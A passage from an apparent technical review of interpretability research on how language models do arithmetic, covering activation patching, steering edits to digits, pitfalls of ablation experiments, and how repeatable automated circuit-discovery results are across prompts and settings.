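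One detail of the patching results is harder to reconcile with a transfer over two layers. Suppose the source problem is 300+250 and the target is 400+120. If the second operand arrives in layer 15 and the first in layer 16 (counted from 0), then between these layers the last token holds only the second operand. Patching the last token there should give 400+250 = 650, and patching the other positions should give 300+120 = 420, so neither patch should produce the source sum, 550.

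Yan nevertheless reports about 99 percent success for patching the other positions across the range of layers that includes this point. The paper gives one rounded figure for the whole range, which might hide a dip at the last layer. Alternatively, layer 16 may transfer both operands on these prompts.

### Editing digits at the last token

Since the answer depends only on the last token after the transfer, Yan tried to change single digits by editing the vector there. For each digit, the program calculates a direction in the residual stream. For example, the direction for a 5 in the tens place of sums in the 400s is the average vector for such sums with a 5 in the tens place, minus the average for all other sums in the 400s, scaled to length 1. The edit is

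h′ = h − β u(old digit) + α u(new digit)

where h is the last token's vector, u is the direction for a digit, and α and β set the strength of the edit. If the sum is 423, replacing the 2 with a 5 should make the model answer 453, and any other answer counts as a failure. Yan chose α and β on a small set of edits and kept them fixed for the rest.

Edits worked when the direction came from sums with the same next-higher digit as the sum being edited. For example, a direction for the tens digit learned from sums in the 400s can change 423 to 453. Edits succeeded far less often when Yan used that direction on sums with a different hundreds digit, even though the intended change was the same.

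Yan recovered most of the lost success with a rotation, calculated to best align the directions for all the digits in one context, such as sums in the 400s, with those in another, such as sums in the 700s. A direction from the 400s, once rotated, works in the 700s nearly as well as a direction learned there. A random rotation did not help, and neither did one calculated for the wrong context, so the improvement depends on using the rotation specific to the two contexts.

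A rotation preserves angles, so if one closely aligns the two sets of directions, the digits have the same arrangement relative to each other in both contexts, and only the orientation of the whole arrangement differs. Yan measured this by comparing directions for the sum of the two units digits across problems with different tens digits. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, fell from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28 (counting layers from 1). After rotation, it was at least 0.99 at every layer in this range.

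This helps explain how Baeumel and colleagues could change one digit at a time by swapping neuron activations without matching the neighbouring digits. They intervened in layers 15 to 24, and in the first of these layers the directions are still nearly the same in every context. Later, the model has to output a single token such as "453", which may be why its representation of one digit comes to depend on the next digit.

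Yan uses a rotation to translate between contexts, but the edits do not show that the model itself performs such a rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark's proposal that models add numbers by adding angles is a separate claim.

Larger changes to a digit failed more often when Yan used directions from another context without rotating them. Yan attributes this to larger edits involving more carries, but replacing one digit of a finished sum never causes a carry. Changing 423 to 493, for example, leaves the 4 and the 3 unchanged. A more likely reason is that a larger change must move the vector further, so an error in the direction matters more.

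The directions also depend somewhat on the prompt's wording. Those learned from "Calculate:" prompts worked about as well on two of three paraphrases, but much worse on the third.

### Why damage to early layers does not locate arithmetic

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* reports very different results for Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model with 28 layers. The researchers zeroed the output of one attention layer at a time and tested the model on 4,401 expressions, such as 2\*(3+4), that it answers correctly when intact. The model got 95.7 percent of them wrong without attention in layer 0, 42.2 percent without it in layer 1, 21.1 percent without it in layer 5 and 24.2 percent without it in layer 7. Removing attention from any single layer after 19 had little effect.

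The same experiment measured how often an intermediate result, such as the 7 in this example, was still visible with the logit lens. The paper's text lists layers 5, 11 and 19 as the most important for this, but a figure caption lists layers 9, 13 and 19.

The effect of layer 0 does not necessarily contradict the finding that Llama-3-8B can do without operand-specific attention until layer 15, because zeroing an attention layer also removes whatever it adds to all arithmetic problems alike, which context-aware mean ablation preserves. Both results can hold if early attention prepares the tokens in a way that the model needs, without passing the value of one operand to another.

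Such preparation may have nothing to do with arithmetic. The damage may extend to other tasks, as it did when Nepal and colleagues removed the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The study of operator precedence reports results only for arithmetic, so we can't tell from it whether other tasks were affected.

Bair and colleagues tested several tasks in Llama-3.2-3B. They found a few heads in the first two layers, which they call "universal heads", whose removal harms almost every ability. The table shows accuracy in percent and compares two of these heads with the five their method selected for mathematics. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the ending that best continues a short description. Guessing gives 25 percent on both HellaSwag and MMLU.

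| Llama-3.2-3B | Plain arithmetic | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 68.3 | 65.7 | 70.5 | 60.4 |
| Without layer 0, head 22 | 35.8 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 53.5 |
| Without layer 1, head 23 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 28.2 | 24.8 |
| Without five mathematics heads | 14.7 | 24.8 | 70.2 | 59.2 |

Removing head 23 of layer 1 lowers arithmetic scores more than removing all five mathematics heads together, but it also reduces the model to guessing on HellaSwag and MMLU and leaves it unable to solve any of the programming problems in a separate test. Removing the five mathematics heads hardly changes the HellaSwag and MMLU scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a similar head from layer 1 made the model repeat a sentence over and over instead of solving the problem, so its wrong answers don't show whether it could still add.

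The damage from removing attention in early layers also varies with the test. Removing all the attention in layer 1 broke 42.2 percent of the short expressions, while removing a single head from that layer broke nearly every answer in Bair and colleagues' arithmetic test. The prompts and scoring differ, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but they show that a single percentage is weak evidence of what an early layer does.

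The same distinction appears in a hybrid model, Falcon-H1-0.5B. Each of its 36 blocks combines attention with a state space model, another mechanism for passing information between positions. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed attention from one third of the blocks at a time.

| Attention removed from | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
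|---|---|---|---|
| No blocks | 40.0 | 56.8 | 73.6 |
| First third | 4.0 | 27.8 | 24.4 |
| Middle third | 0.0 | 44.1 | 55.5 |
| Last third | 26.0 | 55.3 | 65.9 |

Each ablation was tested on 50 GSM8K questions, so the scores of 4 and 0 percent correspond to two correct answers and none. Early and middle attention therefore look equally important on GSM8K, but not on MMLU or ARC-Challenge. On both of those tests, the model is close to guessing without early attention, but when middle attention is removed it keeps well over half of its advantage over guessing.

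## Why an ablation can mislead, 2023 to 2026

Removing an early attention layer can ruin a model's arithmetic even if that layer does nothing specific to arithmetic. Ablation can also miss a component that normally contributes to the answer, because the model may keep answering correctly without it. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers traced such errors to several causes, mostly on tasks other than arithmetic. Some models have spare components, or components that counteract each other. Other errors come from the experiment itself, for example from the replacement value, the code or the score.

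### When later layers make up the loss

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect was how much a layer's output added to the logit of the model's top answer, according to the logit lens. The total effect was how much that logit dropped when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers recompute.

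The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation removes a layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. To find out why, they decoded every layer's output again after the ablation. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, a response they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less than they did without the ablation.

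At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. If an attention layer adds 3 to the logit of 32 and later layers restore 70 percent of that, ablating the attention layer lowers the logit by only 0.9. Ranking layers by ablation would then place it below a layer that adds 1 without any compensation. An earlier hypothesis was that dropout, a training method that deletes random activations, causes this behaviour, but this model was trained without it.

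### Repair or counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that compensate for an ablation already respond to the ablated signal in the intact model, although the term "self-repair" suggests that they switch on when others fail. For example, a late MLP layer might lower the logit of 32 in proportion to how strongly earlier layers raise it. Ablating one of those earlier layers would then make the MLP layer lower the logit less, which looks like repair. Ahmad et al. call such a component a counterweight.

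A single ablation can't separate the two explanations, so Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in steps. They paired prompts with opposite answers. If a component's activation is a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, they set it to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

The dose λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 midway between the two prompts, and −1 at the partner's value. The contribution of a later component to the answer should then follow a straight line,

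E(λ) = c + γλ

where γ is negative for a counterweight and positive for a "relay", which passes the signal on. A backup that switches on would instead stay at its resting level until the signal had fallen far enough. In this hypothetical example, the switch turns on when λ falls below 0.5.

| Dose λ | Counterweight, E = 1 − λ | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
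| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

An experimenter who compares only the intact model with an ablation at λ = 0 gets the same result for both.

Ahmad and colleagues ran the test on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the dose on these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions whose outputs decode to words such as "true" or "wrong". The slope of contribution against dose was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, and negative for 52 of those 68. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range.

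They also tested GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary, changing the dose on two heads that copy the right name. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, was for a head that normally makes the right name less likely. Five known backup heads had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

These results are good evidence that many components respond gradually, and that this response is already present in the intact model. But the extra doses lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might fit equally well. Ahmad and colleagues also do not rule out backups that are inactive until an ablation. A negative slope doesn't mean that a component opposes the answer in the intact model. For example, a component with c = 0.6 and γ = −0.2 adds 0.4 to the right answer at full dose and 0.6 at the midpoint.

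The 2023 results partly fit this account. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation at middle layers was roughly proportional to the lost contribution. When they ablated attention layer 23, almost all of the downstream response came from late MLP layers, which lowered the top answer's logit less than they had before the ablation.

Normalisation could also produce apparent repair, because removing a component can make the residual stream smaller, and the model's rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. In the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, this rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response.

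### Searching for backups

Whichever explanation is right, a ranking based on single ablations will miss components that matter only after others are gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, propose a way to find them. The experimenter starts with a set S of components already known to matter and scores every other component u by

growth(u) = effect of removing u when S is already gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

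Each effect is the squared change in the logits, after subtracting any shift common to all tokens, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. Testing a head takes two runs, so it is practical to test every head.

In GPT-2 small, removing the three main heads that copy the right name lowered that name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ranking heads by how much their direct contribution grew after the removal placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. The best score based only on the intact model reached 67 percent, and the best score measured only after the removal reached 77 percent.

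The result depended on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. When they used these sets as S, the figure was 40 percent, no better than chance.

They also tested whether the selected heads make up for the loss. After removing the three main heads, they froze the eight highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when random heads were frozen instead. Freezing can show whether a component's change in output makes up for the loss, but telling a counterweight from a switch still requires several doses, because both change their output.

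The method needs a known set to start from and is less accurate elsewhere. Growth correlated positively with the effect of freezing in eleven of twelve tests, which covered four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The tests involved names and repeated tokens, not arithmetic.

### Spare routes for the third operand

Arithmetic in Llama-3-8B provides a similar case. Mamidanna and colleagues narrowed the transfer of operands for A + B + C to five heads, but only three had clear roles. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, worked out what the other two do. They needed reference descriptions of the components to test whether AI agents could explain a circuit, so they ran their own interventions on 99 problems that the model answers correctly. The table shows the effect of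 zeroing the heads that attend to the third operand.

| Heads already removed | Next head removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Layer 15, head 3 | 100% | 74.7% |
| None | Layer 15, head 31 | 100% | 98.0% |
| Layer 15, head 3 | Layer 15, head 31 | 74.7% | 41.4% |
| Layer 15, heads 3 and 31 | Layer 16, head 1 | 41.4% | 12.1% |

Removing head 31 of layer 15 causes a 2-point drop in the intact model and a 33-point drop once head 3 is gone. Khan and colleagues call it a backup head, but this can't be self-repair, because both heads are in the same layer and receive the same input, so zeroing one can't change the other's output. Head 31 carries the third operand even when head 3 is intact, and the model usually needs only one good copy, as in the maximum example from mediation analysis. Head 1 of layer 16 could respond to the ablation because it comes later, but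 these figures don't show whether it does.

Yu and Ananiadou could remove many heads from Llama-7B one at a time with little loss, and some of those heads may be spare routes of this kind.

### Answers that are readable but not needed

The circuit Khan and colleagues examined also contains four late components whose outputs often decode to the right answer. The table compares them with the MLP in layer 20.

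| Component | Answer among the top decoded tokens | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 MLP | 5.1% of problems (top five) | 73.7% |
| Layer 29 MLP | 39.4% (top five) | 100% |
| Layer 31 MLP | 56.6% (top five) | 99.0% |
| Layer 26, head 3 | 39.4% (top three) | 100% |
| Layer 28, head 18 | 45.5% (top three) | 100% |

The logit lens would pick out the four components that the model can do without, but miss the layer 20 MLP, which the model needs. This MLP probably supplies information in a form that the lens can't decode, and later layers turn that information into the answer.

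Self-repair, another possible cause of a strong read-out with a weak ablation effect, is unlikely for some of these components. Layer 31 is the last layer, so no later layer can make up for its loss. Its MLP adds 15.67 to the answer's logit on average, but it also adds between 14.5 and 15.1 to the logits of the operands and of partial sums such as A + B, so it raises the answer's logit relative to theirs by only 0.6 to 1.2. Yan zeroed the two heads at the same time as other late heads, with almost no loss in two-number addition, so at least on that task, no other late head has to replace them.

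The result for the layer 29 MLP is less clear, because the two layers after it could compensate for its removal. Removing one MLP at a time also doesn't show that the model could do without the MLPs of layers 29 and 31 together. Layer 31 neurons like the one Nikankin and colleagues describe may well push towards the right answer, but on problems like Khan and colleagues', that answer is usually ahead before layer 31 adds anything.

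Of the three AI agents in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro described seven of the ten components wrongly, often because it treated a strong read-out as evidence of a causal role. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a similar gap with linear probes. They trained three small transformers from scratch to find the digit at position D of a number N in base B, counting positions from 0 at the right. The answer is ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B. For N = 347, B = 10 and D = 1, 347/10 rounds down to 34, and dividing 34 by 10 leaves a remainder of 4. The models got 99.8 percent of new problems right.

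Probes could recover the quotient, here 34.7, almost perfectly at the token for D (R² = 0.96). The models therefore seemed to follow the formula and use the quotient to produce the answer. Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing the vectors that the answer positions received from that token with the corresponding vectors from another problem. If the models relied on the quotient stored there, using the vectors for N = 952 should change the answer from 4 to 5.

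The replacement never changed the answer when the other problem differed only in N or only in B, but when it differed only in D, the models gave the other problem's answer 99.8 percent of the time. The answer positions therefore use that token only to determine which digit to output, even though the quotient can also be read from it. Much of this information could be read even from untrained networks with random weights. The experiment covers one route in small models, which may still compute a quotient at the answer positions.

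### Zero or average

The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the component's output. Suppose an activation is 5 on one prompt and 3 on its partner. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about which prompt the model is reading. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, zero is a dose of −4, four times as far from the midpoint as either real value. Zeroing the activation therefore removes both the difference between the prompts and a constant that later layers may rely on for every prompt.

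Averaging over a balanced set of prompts keeps the constant part of the activation, but it is not neutral for every pair. If the average is 4 and a pair has activations of 4.6 and 4.4, mean ablation gives a dose of −5, on a scale where the pair's own activations are 1 and −1. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found that the mean activation of one of the two name-copying heads fell outside the range between the paired prompts' values for 40 percent of pairs, compared with 8 percent for the other head.

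In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) gives an example in which the choice reverses the conclusion. The study examines copying a number from written reasoning, not mental calculation. The model receives a full written solution to a GSM8K word problem and only has to state the final answer. The two smallest models mostly copy the last number. When Liu added a sentence with a wrong answer to the end of the solution, they repeated the wrong number in 87 to 95 percent of cases.

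Liu ranked heads by how much attention they pay to the answer in the written solution, then removed the highest-ranked ones.

| Model | Accuracy, intact | Top five heads zeroed | Largest reported loss under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.0% | 79.0% | 6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 33.5 points (20 heads) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.7% | 64.8% | 52 points (20 heads) |

Under zero ablation, Llama seems to depend on a few heads, since zeroing random sets of five did not reduce its accuracy. Qwen relies on more heads. In a separate test, its accuracy was 85.5 percent without 14 heads but only 22.0 percent without 20. In Gemma, zeroing just head 4 of layer 14, which is not among the top five, lowered accuracy by 19.4 points.

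Replacing that head's output with its average caused a drop of only 0.5 points. Gemma probably depends on something the head supplies on every prompt, not on information about the particular answer. Yet mean ablation of 20 heads had a large effect in Gemma, so the heads as a group do carry information about the answer. Llama had the largest drop when Liu zeroed five heads but the smallest under mean ablation, though the numbers of heads differ.

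Many arithmetic results, including those of Yu and Ananiadou and of Bair and colleagues, come from zeroing heads. This also removes any constant part of a head's output, which may account for some of the damage. Activation patching can check this. In Llama-3-8B, Khan and colleagues zeroed head 21 of layer 16, which attends to the first operand, and accuracy fell from 100 to 19.2 percent. Blocking only its attention to the first operand reduced accuracy to 10.1 percent, while blocking its attention to the second or third had no effect. When they inserted the head's output from a problem with a different first operand, the model gave the answer to the altered sum in 98 percent of cases, which a missing constant can't explain.

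### Removing the wrong slice

Some published code for removing an attention head may not remove it. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing implementation and found this error. An attention layer joins its heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which mixes them. To remove a head, the program has to zero that head's slice before the multiplication, but the audited code zeroed a slice of the same width afterwards, when the outputs were already mixed.

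Suppose a layer has two heads, which output the single numbers z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1, and the output matrix combines them as

y₁ = z₁ + 2z₂ = 5

y₂ = 4z₁ + z₂ = 13

| Intervention | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 13 |
| Remove head 1 correctly (z₁ = 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Zero the first slice of the output (y₁ = 0) | 0 | 13 |

Head 1 contributes 3 to y₁ and 12 to y₂. The faulty version removes the 3 but leaves the 12, and it also removes the 2 that head 2 contributes to y₁. A program can make the same mistake with weights if it zeroes the part of the output matrix that produces one slice of the layer's output, rather than the head's own block.

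Huang compared the two versions for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a task that requires repeating a sequence of four words. The effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.06), and the two versions had no heads in common among their five most important. DistilGPT2, a smaller model, gave the same result. The remedy is to test automatically, before the experiment, that the program zeroes exactly one head's slice of the matrix's input and leaves the rest unchanged.

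### Floors, ceilings and matched controls

Even a correct ablation tells us little if the score doesn't reflect its effect. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's 200 addition problems correctly, so removing any of its heads could not lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5 percent on the copying task, where an ablation could cut the probability of the right word from 95 to 55 percent without changing any answers. Huang therefore used the log probability of the right answer, which can still change in both cases.

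The same limit affects the results for Llama-3-8B, because Khan and colleagues kept only problems that the model gets right. Removing the layer 29 MLP left accuracy at 100 percent, but patching it from a problem with a different operand raised the logit of that problem's answer by about 1.3. The MLP affects the output, but not enough to change the model's answer on these problems.

An ablation's effect needs a baseline, because removing any head may do some damage. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and measured their effects again on 100 new ones. Removing one of these heads lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average. For 1,000 random sets of five heads, the mean drop was 0.029.

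Random heads are a weak control here because three of the five selected heads are in layer 0, and removing early heads often damages every task. Huang therefore also drew 1,000 sets with as many heads in each layer as the selected set, excluding the selected heads themselves. Their mean effect was 0.051, and none had as large an effect as the selected heads. This control serves the same purpose as the size-matched controls for weight edits. However, Huang removed the heads one at a time and averaged their effects, so neither comparison would reveal heads that can replace each other.

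The selected heads clearly matter for copying, but the evidence that they are specific to it is weak. Their average effect was 0.139 larger on copying than on addition, and about 8 percent of random sets of heads showed a difference at least that large. In a planned repeat with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27 percent of random sets matched it. Addition is also a poor control because GPT-2 small already gives the right sum an average log probability of −7.44, or about 0.06 percent. A further fall may only mean that the model has become less likely to output a number. A fairer test would compare copying with a task that the model does about as well.

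## Whether the same components are found twice, 2025 to 2026

Several studies, using different methods and prompts, found the same two heads in layers 15 and 16 of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Few published circuits have been confirmed this way. Most come from a single run of an automated search, with one set of prompts and settings. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeated such searches to see whether they would find the same components.

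### Estimating the effect of every connection

Automated searches usually rank connections between components. A connection, or edge, runs from the output of one component, u, to the input of a later one, v. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and a model with 8 billion parameters has about a million. Patching them separately takes one run per connection for every prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from a clean run, a corrupted run and one backward pass, which calculates slopes:

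score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∂M/∂x

Here z and z′ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, x is v's input, and M is a metric such as the logit difference. The score predicts how far M would move if it kept changing at the rate measured on the clean prompt.

This prediction can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced the method, reports an R² of 0.27 between the estimates and the effects of real patching, so the estimates account for only about a quarter of the variation in those effects. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that EAP underestimates a connection when the metric is locally flat around the clean prompt. Suppose M rises one for one with an activation up to 2 and then stays flat. If the activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers M by 2. But the slope at 4 is zero, so EAP scores the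 connection zero.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) addresses this problem with EAP-IG, a method that uses integrated gradients. It averages the slope over several inputs on a straight line between the corrupted and clean prompts. In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 4 gives 2, the correct size of the effect. The search then averages each connection's scores over all prompts and keeps the connections with the largest absolute averages.

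### Measuring overlap

Researchers compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If one search returns {a, b, c, d} and another returns {b, c, d, e}, three connections are in both and five are in at least one, so the index is 0.6.

The index depends heavily on circuit size. If a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside one of 100, the index is only 0.1. The index expected by chance also grows with size. In GPT-2 small, it is about 0.003 for two random circuits of 200 connections and 0.18 for two of 10,000.

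### Searching again with new prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026, first released in October 2025) measured how much the scores themselves vary. They calculated exact mediation effects in GPT-2 small, without gradient approximations, for completing the sentences about John and Mary and for comparing years. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

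An average score can be reliable even when scores vary between prompts. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5 percent of the mean. But if a circuit keeps the top 200 connections and many connections near rank 200 have similar scores, small errors determine which of them are included.

Méloux and colleagues therefore repeated the whole search with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They added a third task, choosing the verb form that agrees with a singular or plural noun. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random from the original set and allows repeats. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model answer differently.

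| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72 percent of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which would require sharing about 89 percent.

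The rows of the table cover different tasks, which may explain why paraphrasing appears to matter less than resampling. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb prompts, and circuits for that task had errors of about 0.75 in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Circuits that reproduce so little of the model's behaviour are weak evidence about whether a good circuit would be stable.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. For the comparison of years in the same Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits of 28 and 10 connections. The circuits shared three connections, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.086. The highest possible index for circuits of these sizes is 0.36.

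### Better estimates and separate templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher replied in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (June 2026) that part of this instability comes from EAP-IG itself. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in an activation, which gives every step between the two prompts equal weight even if the activation changes much more in some steps than in others. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each step by the activation's change in that step and adds up the results.

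They give an example with two branches, A and B, whose outputs are added together. The input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in three steps.

| Step | Change in A | Slope for A | Change in B | Slope for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Patching A changes the output by 2/3 and patching B changes it by 1, which are also their CEAP scores. EAP-IG gives A a score of 5/3 × 2/3, or 10/9, and B a score of 1, so it ranks them in the wrong order. (The paper prints 10/3 and 3, having omitted a factor of one third from both.)

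Wu and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 and Pythia models, using four samples of 1,000 prompts for each template. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but did not consistently reproduce the full model's behaviour better. The gain was therefore mainly in repeatability.

The second part of the reply concerns mixed templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by template, overlapping heavily within each group and hardly at all between them. An average over both groups describes neither well, and it changes with the mix of templates in the sample.

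In one pair of prompts from different templates, the circuits had 712 and 754 connections and shared 164, for a Jaccard index of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave plural verbs 12 percentage points more probability than singular ones, while the circuit found for the first prompt gave singular verbs 22 points more. This is a single chosen example, but it shows that a circuit found for one wording can have the opposite effect on another.

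### Different wordings of the same sum

Circuits for addition seem to depend less on the prompt template than circuits for some other tasks. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sums of two numbers, sums of three, and three ways of asking for a sum in words. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version, keeping 5 percent of connections, and checked whether it also worked on another version. Both circuits transferred in three of the five pairs, and only one did in the other two. Across all four of their tasks and three models, both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs.

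Overlap between circuits predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs in which both circuits transferred and 0.55 for pairs in which only one did. A low index between two addition circuits therefore doesn't show that they work differently.

High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues mixed additions with questions about which object is in which box. The circuit they found on this mixture recovered 92 percent of the full model's logit difference on addition and 70 percent on the box questions. The circuit for addition alone scored below zero on the box questions. With plain EAP, the mixed circuit worked well only for addition.

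Larger changes of format give less overlap. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares the top 1 percent of units for arithmetic in numerals and in words across 13 models. The overlap index averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Models were also much less accurate on words, with a median of 36.4 percent in English compared with 87.4 percent for numerals. Models with more overlap did better in English. Some of the low overlap may therefore reflect failed calculations.

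The circuit a model uses can also depend on the length of the numbers. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) divides addition into 64 subtasks by the lengths of the two operands and finds that Gemma-2-2B does not use equivalent circuits for all of them. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so longer operands also spread the information over more positions.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether the same components recur from one prompt to the next. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, and selected the top 10 percent of components for each of 1,000 prompts as that prompt's circuit. They measured the share of each circuit made up of components selected on at least half of all prompts. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6 percent for heads and MLP layers, but 3.9 percent for individual neurons.

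Earlier results would predict low reuse of neurons for addition. A neuron that promotes sums from 250 to 259 should matter for few prompts, and Yu and Ananiadou's 99 most important neurons changed with every problem. Two researchers could find different neurons just because their samples contain different sums.

High reuse of whole components is also less informative than it seems, because many of them serve every task. Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani compared its circuit with those of the other tasks, then ablated only the components exclusive to addition. Addition lost 95 percent of its accuracy, and the other tasks lost 25 percent.

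### Thousands of reasonable settings

Even with the same prompts, researchers must choose a scoring method, a metric, a replacement value and a circuit size. When Li and Subramani used EAP-IG and relevance patching, another gradient-based method, to find circuits for the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap index of only 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, with an index of 0.56.

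In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied many of these choices together. The study used GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary and took every setting from published software. It combined different search methods, types of ablation, corruptions, metrics, size thresholds, prompt variants and random seeds. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit.

The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. Much of this low overlap comes from differences in size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. According to the published counts, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47 percent of pairs. These pairs could not score above 0.04 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

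Mahale's main measure compares the conclusions drawn from circuits instead of their connections. A program turns each circuit into a short description, such as "late layers, sparse", and the flip rate is the probability that two settings give different descriptions. If eight of ten settings give late layers and two give early layers, 16 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 0.36. The rate over the whole grid was 0.73. The most common description placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common in late layers.

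Comparing only circuits of equal size lowered the flip rate to 0.2746, against 0.4230 for random circuits of the same sizes. The search results are therefore more repeatable than chance. However, these averages mostly combine two very different cases, since nearly nine tenths of the equal-size pairs were circuits with either 10 or 10,000 connections. At 10 connections, the flip rate was 0.45 for discovered circuits and 0.73 for random ones. At 10,000, both rates were zero because such large circuits always received the same description.

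Circuits with different connections might still do the same job, so Mahale also compared which prompts they answered correctly. Two circuits agreed on 60.3 percent of prompts, but chance alone would produce about 59.7 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The result was 0.0146, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right was almost no help in predicting which the other got right. This figure calls for some caution because the seed determines which prompts each setting uses. If a comparison pairs verdicts on different prompts, even identical circuits could have a kappa near zero.

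Using the same metric throughout lowered the overall flip rate from 0.73 to 0.59, more than fixing any other setting. Fixing the seed lowered it by only 0.0009. For descriptions this coarse, the choice of metric matters far more than the sample of prompts, which fits the earlier finding that the metric changes which components of GPT-J appear important.

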